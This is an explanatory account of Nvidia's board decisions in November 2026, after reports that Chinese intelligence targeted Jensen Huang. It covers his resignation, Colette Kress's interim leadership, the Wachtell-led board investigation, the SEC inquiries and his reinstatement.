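# Nvidia's interim leadership and board decisions during Jensen Huang's absence in November 2026

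## Nvidia, its board and the reports about Jensen Huang

Nvidia, a chip company in Santa Clara, California, was one of the most valuable companies in the world in 2026. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and ran it for the next 33 years. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The announcement came two weeks after the first press reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted him. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

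Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, served as interim chief executive for the eleven days between those announcements while keeping her finance post. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair. The board had already opened an investigation into the intelligence reports, and the investigation continued after Huang returned.

### The company and its founder

Nvidia's most important product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia introduced it in 1999 for video games. GPUs became the standard chips for AI because training and running neural networks also take enormous numbers of simple calculations. Nvidia's revenue rose 65 percent to $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, according to its annual review and proxy statement, the document a company sends out before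 its yearly shareholder vote (NVIDIA, 2026). Data centers brought in $193.7 billion of that, about 90 percent, and gaming, the original business, $16 billion.

AI developers depend on Nvidia partly because of software. CUDA, the system for programming its chips, is twenty years old, and much AI code is written for it. Programs that run on one generation of Nvidia chips also run on the next, but developers who switch to another maker's chips have to rework code and find out what breaks. In his letter to shareholders, Huang called the confidence this gives customers "one of the deepest moats we have created".

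Developers can be in this position without owning any chips, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all rent out Nvidia hardware, as do newer firms such as CoreWeave. In his letter, Huang named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta among the companies building on it. He also wrote that Nvidia could foresee more than $1 trillion of revenue from two generations of chips between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027. Nvidia has an interest in promoting that forecast, but its $194 billion in data center sales shows that demand is large. Buyers on that scale plan years ahead, and they care who will be running Nvidia.

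Nvidia in turn depends on the US government, whose export controls require a licence to sell or supply certain advanced chips to some countries, especially China, and to some companies. When the government tightened the controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the top revenue goal for the year in the company's executive pay plan automatically fell by $30 billion, from $190 billion to $160 billion.

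Huang handled much of this himself. According to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), he persuaded President Donald Trump in January to allow advanced chip sales to China, in a deal that gave the US government 25 percent of the profits. He also sat on the president's council of science advisers. In *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that he had dozens of direct reports and had led every quarterly results presentation. She saw no ready successor.

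Huang held about 3.6 percent of Nvidia, and each share carries one vote, so he could not outvote everyone else as some technology founders can with special shares. His power came from other shareholders' support. At the annual meeting in June 2026, he received 16.65 billion votes, the most of any director, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*. That is more than two thirds of all Nvidia shares. The other directors could dismiss him, but he had more shareholder support than any of them.

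### What a board does

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company on their behalf. The board hires a chief executive to run the business from day to day, sets that person's pay and can remove them. It also approves the largest decisions and monitors risks and accounts. Each director owes the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care roughly means finding out what one needs to know before deciding, and loyalty means putting the company ahead of one's own interests and friendships.

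A listed company must also tell the market about major events. When its chief executive leaves, the company files a notice called a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

Nvidia's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, which requires that a majority of directors have no relationship that would interfere with their independent judgment. In practice the test concerns employment, payments and family ties, and it is less clear how friendship counts. A director who has worked beside the chief executive for thirty years or grown rich on the company's stock can pass the test. Nvidia's board decided in 2026 that every director except Huang was independent in this sense.

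The chief executive runs the company, while the chair leads the board's meetings, shapes its agenda and leads the other directors when they judge the chief executive's work. Some companies give both jobs to one person. Nvidia had no chair, although Stanciuc described the position as one that Huang had never relinquished. Its directors explained in the proxy statement that they wanted each member to have "an equal voice" and that Nvidia did not need a chairperson.

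Nvidia did have a lead independent director, chosen each year by a majority of the independent directors. Stephen Neal, a trial lawyer, had held the post since before the 2026 annual meeting. He set the schedule of board meetings, worked on agendas with Huang, called the independent directors together and acted as their go-between with Huang on sensitive matters. He also presided over board meetings when the chief executive was absent. This last duty suggests that Huang presided when he was there, which may be what Stanciuc had in mind.

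### The directors in November 2026

Nvidia's board had eleven members at the start of November. Shareholders had re-elected ten of them in June for one-year terms. The eleventh, Suzanne Nora Johnson, joined on 13 July, the date NVIDIA (2026) had set when it announced her appointment in May. The board had three committees: audit, which oversees the accounts and internal controls; compensation, which deals with pay; and nominating and corporate governance, which looks for new directors. The committee seats below are as of the June meeting, plus the seat Nvidia expected Nora Johnson to take.

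| Director | On the board since | Background | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | 1993 | Co-founder, president and chief executive | None |
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Venture capitalist, at Sutter Hill Ventures until 2020 | Audit, compensation |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | Former head of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software | Audit, governance |
| Mark Stevens | 2008 (also 1993–2006) | Former partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital | Compensation, governance |
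| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Venture investor, former finance chief of Synopsys | Audit (head) |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former marketing chief of the National Football League, former head of Pepsi-Cola North America | Compensation (head) |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Lead independent director; senior counsel at the law firm Cooley | Governance (head) |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | Engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology | Compensation, governance |
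| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former information and digital chief of the drug maker Eli Lilly | Audit, compensation |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Former president of Taco Bell International | Audit, governance |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | July 2026 | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs; heads Pfizer's audit committee | Audit |

Four of the ten independent directors first joined the board before 2000. Two of them, Seawell and Jones, also knew each other from Synopsys, where Seawell was finance chief from 1991 to 1997 while Jones led the company. Nvidia argued in the proxy statement that its long-serving directors were an asset because they had seen the company through good and bad markets. That argument is fair for decisions about chips, but weaker when the board has to judge a founder with whom some of its members have worked for three decades.

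YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) made this point most forcefully. The small outlet, which campaigns on human rights, noted that Jones held about seven million Nvidia shares in June, worth some $1.5 billion. It also traced Neal's connection through Cooley, the firm that incorporated Nvidia in 1993 and where Nvidia's general counsel had been a partner for 20 years. None of this breaks Nasdaq's rules, and a large shareholding can make a director tougher as easily as more lenient. Some shareholders had already opposed Neal, who received 2.23 billion votes against him in June, the most of any director and equal to about 9 percent of all shares.

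Neal's background suited the coming problem, since he had spent years advising boards and had helped clients through internal and government investigations. But none of the director biographies Nvidia published listed a post in intelligence or export control.

### The press reports

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive of a Singapore data center company, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and is not related to Jensen Huang. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduced the newspaper's central passage, which also reported that surveillance of her had revealed "a close relationship" with him.

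Her company, Megaspeed, rents out access to Nvidia GPUs. US authorities are investigating it on suspicion of helping advanced Nvidia technology reach China. Accounts differ on whether she still worked there. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026) called her a former top executive, but two days later CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) described her as one of its leaders.

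In Nvidia's first response, a spokesperson told ABC News that Jensen Huang talks with thousands of customer executives a year and that his dealings with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected". The spokesperson was also confident that the US government would tell Nvidia about anyone it considered a threat to American industry. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the reports baseless smears. Neither Alice Huang nor Megaspeed replied to ABC's questions. The Times had also reported that Trump received a briefing on the intelligence and took no action. The White House did not immediately comment.

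TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) summarized a second Times report, published on 6 November, about a memo that had circulated among senior Trump officials in the spring. According to the memo, the businesswoman was a recruit of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and her task was to learn about American AI chips and possibly to influence Huang to push for China to get Nvidia's most advanced processors. The Times also reported that US agencies had kept her under electronic surveillance for at least a year. The Republican leaders of three House committees now wanted Huang to explain the relationship in a closed-door briefing.

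Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the company shares no classified information with customers and that customers do not ask it to lobby Washington over China. He added that Beijing promoted its own chip makers and strictly limited imports of Nvidia's data center products. His point about imports weakens the allegation somewhat but does not refute it. A government that restricts a product has a less obvious reason to run an agent to obtain it, but it can want the best foreign chips for a few purposes while protecting its own industry from them. The memo also mentioned gathering information.

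### What Huang admitted

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia published a statement from its board and an email from Huang to employees, titled *A Message to Our Company*. The board announced its investigation and said that it had "no reason to believe" national security or company secrets had been compromised and that it had confidence in Huang.

Huang wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife and that there was no excuse for it. He told colleagues, directors and shareholders that he had "fallen short" of his responsibility to them. He addressed "the national security concerns raised in news reports" only by saying that he supported the board's investigation and would cooperate fully. He did not name anyone, mention Megaspeed or describe any contact with an intelligence service. The company said the same day that he was committed to continuing to lead it, according to ABC News' *NVIDIA announces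 investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations* (2026).

Huang has acknowledged the infidelity but has not confirmed who the other person was. Many outlets nevertheless treated her identity as established. CBS News wrote on 11 November, without qualification, that he had been having an affair with Alice Huang. The timing of the message makes this an easy inference, but it rests on press reports and what unnamed officials told reporters.

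The public evidence for the spying allegation is weaker still. US intelligence officials reportedly believe it, but the public has seen neither the intelligence nor the memo. Newsroom America repeated Newsweek's caution that nobody had proved that she was a spy or that she had gained any advantage for Beijing. *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026), which drew on CNBC reporting, included the same caution.

On 11 November, after Huang's email, The New York Times reported that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia vice president who reported directly to him, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. The email neither confirms nor rules this out, because "I was unfaithful to my wife" could refer to one relationship or several.

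These private matters concern the board because of the positions the people held. A chief executive who is close to a customer may favor that customer, and Megaspeed was buying export-controlled chips. A chief executive who is close to a subordinate has a say in her pay and promotion. Directors with a duty of care would have to look into both possibilities even if no intelligence service had been involved.

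### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- 29 October: The New York Times reports that US officials consider Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset and that she has a close relationship with Jensen Huang.
- 30 October: China's foreign ministry rejects the report.
- 31 October: ABC News publishes Nvidia's reply that his contact with her was not unusual.
- 6 November: The New York Times reports on the memo about her alleged recruitment and on the request from three House committees.
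- 8 November: The board announces an independent investigation and expresses confidence in Huang.
- 8 November: Huang admits in an email to staff that he was unfaithful to his wife.
- 10 November: The independent directors hire the lawyer Joon H. Kim and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz, to investigate.
- 11 November: The New York Times reports a relationship between Huang and an Nvidia vice president; the board meets late into the night.
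- 12 November: Nvidia announces Huang's resignation, names Kress interim chief executive and Jones chair, and files a Form 8-K. The interval begins.
- 17 November: Nvidia announces a standing board committee on national security and export controls, as Betz (2026), in *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance*, reported.
- 23 November: Nvidia announces that the board has reinstated Huang. The interval ends, and the investigation continues.

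## The board's investigation of the foreign intelligence reports

Nvidia's board announced its investigation on Sunday 8 November, ten days after the first press reports about Alice Huang. The published announcement was six sentences long, and the directors have since said little more about what they set out to examine.

### The statement of 8 November

The board gave its reason in the first sentence, citing "recent reporting" that Jensen Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". It mentioned no complaint from inside Nvidia or warning from the government. The word "target" presents Huang as a possible victim, since a person can be targeted without knowing it or giving anything away. The board did not mention Megaspeed, export controls or any relationship, all of which the press had covered.

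The board arranged for a committee of independent directors to oversee the investigation, with help from independent outside lawyers. Boards usually do this when investigating their own chief executive, because the company's in-house lawyers work for him. The board did not name the committee's members.

The directors then called US national and economic security "paramount to the interests of NVIDIA and its shareholders". This wording has some legal use because it ties the country's security to the directors' fiduciary duty. A board that has taken this position can act against a successful chief executive over a security problem and still argue that it is serving shareholders.

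The fourth sentence is the most questionable. In it, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, but that it would "examine all available information". YAC News pointed out that the directors wrote this before they had hired anyone to investigate. A board that has not yet investigated often has no reason to suspect anything. Most readers would have taken the sentence as reassurance, though read literally it only describes what the directors knew at the time.

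The directors could have said that they had not reached a view. They did have some reason to offer reassurance, because markets would open the next morning and a spy inquiry announced without it could have looked like an accusation.

"All available information" also covers less than it seems to. The evidence that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence is largely secret. A private law firm cannot demand classified files, and its lawyers need security clearance and the government's consent to read them. The board has access mainly to Nvidia's own emails, calendars, sales records and staff. These sources could show what Huang did and what Megaspeed received, but they are much less likely to show whom Alice Huang was working for.

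The board ended its statement by saying that Huang supported the review and would cooperate with it, and that it had "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team". Including the team was careless, because the people around Huang were likely to be the main witnesses. The board also promised updates "as appropriate", which committed it to very little. The same directors accepted Huang's resignation three days later.

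### Joon H. Kim and Wachtell

On Tuesday 10 November, Nvidia published a one-sentence statement from "the independent members" of its board, who had hired Joon H. Kim and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz, for "a thorough and independent investigation". The earlier statement had been issued in the name of the whole board, which still included Huang. A company spokesman had said that Huang would take no part in choosing the lawyers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*).

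Kim once served as acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the Manhattan federal prosecutor's office that handles many of the country's biggest fraud and national security cases. Before that he was second-in-command there under Preet Bharara. He joined Wachtell only in October 2026, and Nvidia hired the firm on 9 November, according to *Wachtell, Nvidia's pick for Huang probe, built reputation in boardroom battles* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne.

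In 2021, Kim was one of two lawyers who led the New York attorney general's inquiry into Andrew Cuomo while Cuomo was still governor. Kim had subpoena power in that inquiry, which he lacks at Nvidia. The attorney general published the report, but Nvidia's board has not promised to publish anything.

Wachtell is best known for defending boards. Its founding partner Martin Lipton devised the poison pill, a defense against hostile takeovers, in the 1980s. In a 2010 memo quoted by AsiaOne, Lipton cautioned boards that an inquiry into their own company can get out of hand, and that an expensive one without clear limits may make a crisis worse. This is ordinary advice, though someone who distrusts Nvidia's board might conclude that it picked a firm likely to keep the inquiry short. Wachtell has also done tougher work. The National Basketball Association hired it to investigate alleged misconduct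 at the Phoenix Suns after a 2021 news report, and published its findings the following year.

Reuters listed OpenAI, but not Nvidia, among Wachtell's clients. OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips, but that connects Nvidia to Wachtell only distantly. Most of the published doubts have been about the directors who oversee Kim.

Nvidia did not name those directors in its statements of 8, 10 or 23 November. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the inquiry had told the Financial Times that Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, would probably lead it. Neal used to run Cooley, a law firm with long ties to Nvidia. Harvey Jones is another natural candidate because he sits on both standing committees that deal with complaints and investigations, but YAC News noted that Nvidia had not said whether he was part of this inquiry.

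Supermicro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, disclosed more in a similar position. In April 2026 it announced an independent investigation after an arrest in a case about GPUs allegedly sent to China in breach of export controls. It named Scott Angel, its newest board member, and Tally Liu, who headed the audit committee, as the directors in charge (Fortune, 2026). A new director has less history with management to defend. Nvidia also had a new director, Suzanne Nora Johnson, who joined in July, but it is not known whether she is on the committee.

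### How such an investigation works

Internal investigations of this kind usually follow the same sequence. Nvidia has confirmed the early part of this one but very little of the rest.

The board passes a resolution that sets up the committee, defines the questions it will investigate, and states whether it can act on its findings or only make recommendations. The wording matters because lawyers investigate what their client asks them to. Nvidia has confirmed that the committee exists but has not published its mandate.

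According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (2026), CNBC reported that the review would examine whether anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. This is the best outside description of the scope, but it does not clearly cover Huang's reported relationship with a subordinate, or whether Nvidia knew that its chips might end up in China. The board's description of the inquiry on 23 November used almost the same words as its description on 8 November.

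To preserve records, the lawyers in such an investigation tell staff to delete nothing, have the technology department switch off automatic deletion, and copy laptops and phones. Personal phones are often a problem because a company has no automatic right to search them, and private messages are more likely to be there than in company email. Nvidia has not described this step in any of its statements, but it has probably taken it, since skipping it while regulators are asking questions would be reckless.

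Lawyers usually read the documents first, then interview witnesses, and leave the main subject until late so that they can confront him with what they have found. They start each interview by warning the witness that they represent the client who hired them, not the witness, and that the client may pass on what the witness says. American lawyers call this an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case.

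Kim cannot force anyone to talk. Employees normally cooperate because Nvidia can dismiss them if they refuse, but outsiders such as Alice Huang can ignore him. Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* reports that Megaspeed had begun an internal investigation by 29 October. Megaspeed has no duty to share the results.

Jensen Huang was an outsider during the interval, and the board could no longer threaten his job. Inside the Suits' *Cooperating with the committee investigating him* (2026) quotes a 17 November statement in which he promised to keep cooperating. Nvidia has confirmed that commitment but has not confirmed that Kim has interviewed him.

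Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication between lawyers and their client. A related rule protects what lawyers write when they expect litigation. The protection belongs to the client, who can waive it. It does not cover the underlying facts, so an email from Huang to Megaspeed does not become privileged just because Kim has read it. In most US courts, a company that gives its lawyers' report to the government can no longer withhold it from shareholders who sue. Boards therefore have a reason to keep written reports short or avoid them.

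Kim presents his findings to the committee, often orally, and the committee or the full board decides what to do. Nvidia gave no timetable, but Reuters wrote that such inquiries take weeks or months and can lead to governance changes, extra oversight or action against executives.

No general rule requires a company to publish the findings of a board investigation, although securities law may force it to disclose particular facts. Some boards release a full report, and others release a paragraph. Supermicro's 2024 investigation produced a brief public conclusion that there was "no evidence of fraud or misconduct". Nvidia has not said what it will publish. A conclusion as short as Supermicro's would do little to settle the doubts about Huang, because outsiders could not see what Kim had examined.

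### The government's own inquiries

Government agencies have stronger powers than Kim, but they are asking different questions. The table compares the board's investigation with the SEC's and with counterintelligence, meaning efforts to detect and stop foreign spying.

| | Board's investigation | SEC inquiry | Counterintelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did a foreign intelligence effort reach Huang and do damage? | Did Nvidia mislead investors or break accounting rules? | What is a foreign intelligence service doing, and how can the US stop it? |
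| Powers | Can search company records and require employees to cooperate | Can subpoena documents and sworn testimony once it opens a formal investigation | Can carry out secret surveillance, often under a court order, and demand some records |
| Usual result | A private report, discipline or new rules | Civil charges and fines, a settlement, or no action | A secret assessment, a warning to the target, or sometimes a prosecution |

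The Wall Street Journal reported the SEC's civil inquiry on 17 November. The inquiry partly concerned whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, according to *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* (Almazora, 2026). The newspaper could not establish the inquiry's full scope. The SEC does not comment on whether investigations exist, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, as *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (Prokerala, 2026) noted.

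Almazora wrote that the disclosure questions centered on Asia. Nvidia had stopped reporting its Singapore revenue separately in 2025, and it had denied that Huang's relationship with Alice Huang was unusual. Both are plausible subjects, but they are informed guesses because the Journal did not know the scope. The board's 8 November statement could be another subject, since investors also read it. The SEC could ask what information the directors had when they wrote that they had no reason to believe there was a problem.

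In May 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining was driving its gaming sales, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to show that the sales were fake. It could bring a similar case if Nvidia knew that sales in Southeast Asia depended on buyers who were sending chips on to China and did not tell investors. So far nobody has shown publicly that Nvidia did this.

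Reuters had reported by 20 November that the SEC was also looking at possible accounting issues, according to Tangermann's (2026) *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*. Tangermann also quoted Elon Musk's claim that many of Huang's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". Musk offered no evidence in the quoted remark, and no report has tied the SEC's questions to it. His claim, if true, would matter for the accounts because companies have to disclose large commitments to suppliers. The inquiry was still at an early stage on 21 November and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

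Much less is known about the counterintelligence work. The FBI leads this work inside the United States, but it is not clear how much of the surveillance of Alice Huang it conducted, or whether it has an open case on anyone at Nvidia. Jensen Huang reportedly met her several times while US agencies were watching her (Revell, 2026, *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among those who received the classified memo about her, according to the Free Press Journal's *Classified US Memo Raises National Security Concerns*.

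US officials later gave congressional staff a somewhat different account. China's Ministry of State Security may have been surveilling Alice Huang, and it sought information from her after the affair had begun, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. The memo, by contrast, reportedly described her as a recruit with a task. Both accounts could be true of different periods, but they raise different questions. If Chinese intelligence sent her to Jensen Huang, Kim should examine how they met and what she asked him for. If it approached her later, the main problem is what she already knew by then.

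The government has no obligation to share any of this with Kim, but the FBI sometimes warns people whom a foreign service is targeting, in what it calls a defensive briefing. Knowing whether and when Huang received one would make it much easier to judge his conduct afterwards. The board did not mention one in any of its three statements.

Other officials also wanted answers, separately from the Commerce and Justice departments' case on Megaspeed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was looking into possible diversion of chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had used "seemingly illicit sales" to raise its earnings, and in mid-November he demanded answers within ten days from the board and its outside lawyers. The request was strange because ten days is very short for such an investigation, and a private law firm reports to its client, not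 to the Treasury. His question was also much broader than the subject the board had announced.

### Can the inquiry stay independent with Huang back in office?

After Huang resigned, The Information reported that Nvidia would keep investigating, according to *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's 23 November announcement of his reinstatement described the committee as "comprised solely of independent directors" and reiterated that its investigation "will proceed to conclusion". The board has been consistent about completing the investigation, but it reinstated Huang before hearing the result. By the next day, the board's own independence was under scrutiny, according to *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

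The arrangement still works on paper. Kim reports to the committee, not to Huang. Huang owns too few shares to replace the directors by himself, and Jones remains board chair, so Huang does not lead the meetings. Huang's return also gives the investigators some leverage, because the board can again dismiss him if he refuses to answer questions.

The problem is that the directors who will judge Kim's findings have already endorsed Huang. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him, so the committee's members backed him too. The directors also said they were satisfied with his candor, which Kim would normally test. According to Wired's sources, as relayed by Tangermann, a "lack of candor" had frustrated the same board before Huang resigned. If Kim now finds that Huang misled them, the directors will have to admit that their biggest decision of the year was wrong. They may be honest enough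 to do so, but this is a poor way to set up an inquiry.

The board also said that, based on input from senior US officials, it was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Even if the board is right, its judgment covers only the risk of having him in charge from now on, and does not settle what Huang shared with Alice Huang or whether Megaspeed got favorable treatment.

Huang's return also makes it harder for witnesses to talk to Kim. A sales manager, for example, would now be talking about the head of the company rather than a former boss. Stanciuc reported that three of Huang's relatives also work at Nvidia. US law protects many whistleblowers from retaliation, but a nervous employee may still not volunteer information that Kim did not know to ask about.

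Nvidia's directors could have reduced these problems by keeping Huang on leave until Kim finished, adding a new director to oversee the work, or promising to publish the findings. They announced none of these steps when they brought him back. They did announce a search for a chief compliance officer, who will report to the governance committee, but that will not help much with an inquiry already under way.

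Outside pressure may do more to keep the investigation serious. The SEC considers a company's own investigation when it decides on penalties, so a thorough one can save Nvidia money. A lenient report would also be dangerous for Nvidia if the SEC later used subpoenas to uncover what the report had missed. Huang has now testified to Congress under oath, so Kim can check his testimony against Nvidia's records.

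Kim can probably still establish facts independently. The committee's judgment of Huang is harder to trust, and unless Nvidia publishes the findings, outsiders will not be able to tell whether they support that judgment.

### Status in early December

Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its quarterly report, the Form 10-Q. The SEC gives companies of its size 40 days after a quarter ends to file, and Nvidia's quarter had ended on 25 October. According to Inside the Suits, Nvidia had filed each of its six previous quarterly reports on the day it announced its results. This time it announced results on 17 November and promised the report "in the coming weeks".

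The delay was due to problems with Nvidia's internal control over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep its accounts reliable. The company said Huang's testimony to Congress also contributed to its decision to ask for more time (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline due to issues with 'internal control'*).

Nvidia had found material weaknesses, which are flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. They do not show that the published figures are wrong. But they mean that investors can no longer rely on the audit of Nvidia's controls by PwC, its accounting firm, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. Nvidia explained the weaknesses by saying that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone".

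Nvidia made this remarkable admission less than two weeks after its board chair had expressed "every confidence" in Huang. The reference to senior management need not mean him alone, since a company's finance chief shares responsibility for its controls. It is also unclear whether Kim's work uncovered the weaknesses or Nvidia's accountants found them separately.

The board's investigation had extended to Ajay Puri, Nvidia's longtime sales chief, Dina reported. Anyone examining Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed would want to talk to the head of sales, so this does not imply that he did anything wrong. But it does suggest that the inquiry has expanded beyond Huang's private contacts to Nvidia's business. The committee had not published any findings by 5 December.

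## The resignation and the appointment of an interim chief executive

On Wednesday 11 November, three days after declaring their confidence in Jensen Huang, Nvidia's directors accepted his resignation and made Colette Kress interim chief executive. Nvidia gave no reason until 17 November, when Harvey Jones, the new board chair, told investors that Huang's personal behavior had been inconsistent with the company's code of conduct.

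### From confidence to resignation

The board's own investigation is very unlikely to explain the reversal. The independent directors hired Joon H. Kim's firm on Monday 9 November, and the firm could hardly have completed an inquiry into a foreign intelligence effort by Wednesday.

Outside pressure was growing. The House committee chairs who wanted to question Huang had given him until 11 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Some lawmakers were calling on him to resign. A few customers were also nervous. Companies that resell and install Nvidia's hardware told Martin of at least one buyer who was holding back a purchase. The head of one of these companies said the customer did not want to invest while an investigation might still end badly for Nvidia. One delayed order means little to a company of Nvidia's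 size, but the directors had to consider how many more might follow.

On 11 November, The New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with a vice president who reported directly to him. Human Resources Director's *Resigned* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an anonymous source, that the board met that day to consider removing him. He resigned the same day.

The second report gave the board a different problem. The allegation about Alice Huang depended on secret intelligence, so the directors had a decent excuse to wait for Kim. They could look into a relationship with a subordinate much faster, starting by asking Jensen Huang, and ordinary workplace rules cover such relationships. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert who used to run a research center on the subject at the University of Delaware, called relationships with employees a familiar challenge for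 boards, according to Mollman's *Nvidia Scandal Shows Why No CEO Is Above Company Rules*. Elson argued that giving a chief executive special treatment teaches everyone else that the rules depend on rank.

The timing suggests that the second report was decisive, but it is less clear what the directors learned from it. If Huang had not told them about the relationship before 8 November, they had vouched for him without knowing something important and had good reason to feel misled. This would fit the complaint about his "lack of candor" that Wired's sources described. If he had told them, only the publicity was new, and their statement of confidence looks much worse. Nvidia has not publicly said whether he told them.

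### Accepted on Wednesday, announced on Thursday

Two dates are given for Huang's resignation, and both are correct. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) reported that the board had accepted it on 11 November, "effective immediately". The press release also said "effective immediately" but was dated 12 November, so someone who read only the release could easily conclude that Huang left on 12 November.

Nvidia filed the form at 8:52 a.m. Eastern time on 12 November, according to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), an automated summary of the filing. That was 38 minutes before the US stock market opened. The SEC allows four business days for this kind of notice, but Nvidia had good reason to file quickly, because journalists already had sources talking about the board's meeting and the company was due to report quarterly results five days later.

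Huang was out of office for twelve days, counting from the board's decision. The two announcements were eleven days apart.

### How voluntary was it?

On Nvidia's results call on 17 November, Jones told analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily and that the board had unanimously accepted his resignation, as Hanson reported in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. Reuters' source had said the board was considering whether to throw him out.

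These accounts are compatible. Boards that are ready to dismiss a chief executive often let him resign instead, because a resignation is quicker and less humiliating and leaves less to dispute in court. The resignation is then voluntary in the sense that he chose it over dismissal.

The board also had a legal reason to prefer a resignation. Nvidia is a Delaware company, and under Delaware law a board can dismiss its chief executive, but normally only shareholders can remove a director. If the board had fired Huang, he could have kept his seat and continued to attend meetings, see company information and vote. He had also won more shareholder votes in June than any other director. His resignation from all three posts spared the board that situation. The ability to stay on as a director gave Huang bargaining power, although no public evidence shows that he used it.

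The Form 8-K slightly supports Jones's version. A company must disclose when a director resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, and Nvidia disclosed no disagreement. But the rule does not clearly cover a director who agrees to resign before his colleagues fire him for misconduct.

Huang has said little about his resignation. Martin noticed that Nvidia's release did not quote him, which is unusual for a founder leaving after 33 years. On 17 November, Huang wrote on X that he had "created problems for the Board". In the passages Hanson quoted, he did not claim that anyone had forced him out.

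He most likely resigned because he expected the board to dismiss him otherwise. That conclusion rests on one anonymous source and the order of events, so it could be wrong. He may have decided on Wednesday that he could not go on, whatever the directors wanted.

### The stated reason

In its press release, Nvidia called Huang's contributions "profound" and "immeasurable" but did not explain why he was leaving. EconoTimes pointed out that the company had not linked the departure to either the investigation or his message to employees.

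Intel handled a similar case more openly. When its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in June 2018, Intel disclosed the same day his past consensual relationship with an employee and said investigators had confirmed a breach of company policy. Nvidia took five days to give investors a reason, and its explanation was vaguer than Intel's.

Jones gave that reason at the start of the results call, telling analysts that Huang had resigned after the "disclosure" of "personal behavior" that did not fit Nvidia's code of conduct, its standards or its "cultural norms". He then said the company would take no questions about the matter. Eight analysts asked questions over the next 20 minutes or so, and none mentioned Huang by name.

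The sentence is vaguer than it sounds. "Disclosure" could mean that Huang told the board or that the Times made the matter public. "Cultural norms", unlike a written code of conduct, can mean almost anything. "Personal behavior" leaves out Megaspeed, export controls and company secrets, so Jones kept the resignation separate from everything Kim was investigating. This was fair to Huang, since nobody had established that he had done anything wrong in those areas. It also meant that the board had not committed itself to a view of the security question that would prevent his return.

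The code applied to Huang, who was both an employee and a board member. In *Our Code*, Nvidia expects "every NVIDIA employee and board member" to "read, understand, and comply with" the document. According to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang, Nvidia Code Of Conduct And CEO's Apology Explained* (2026), the code covers personal relationships, conflicts of interest and respect at work, and Huang had helped write it.

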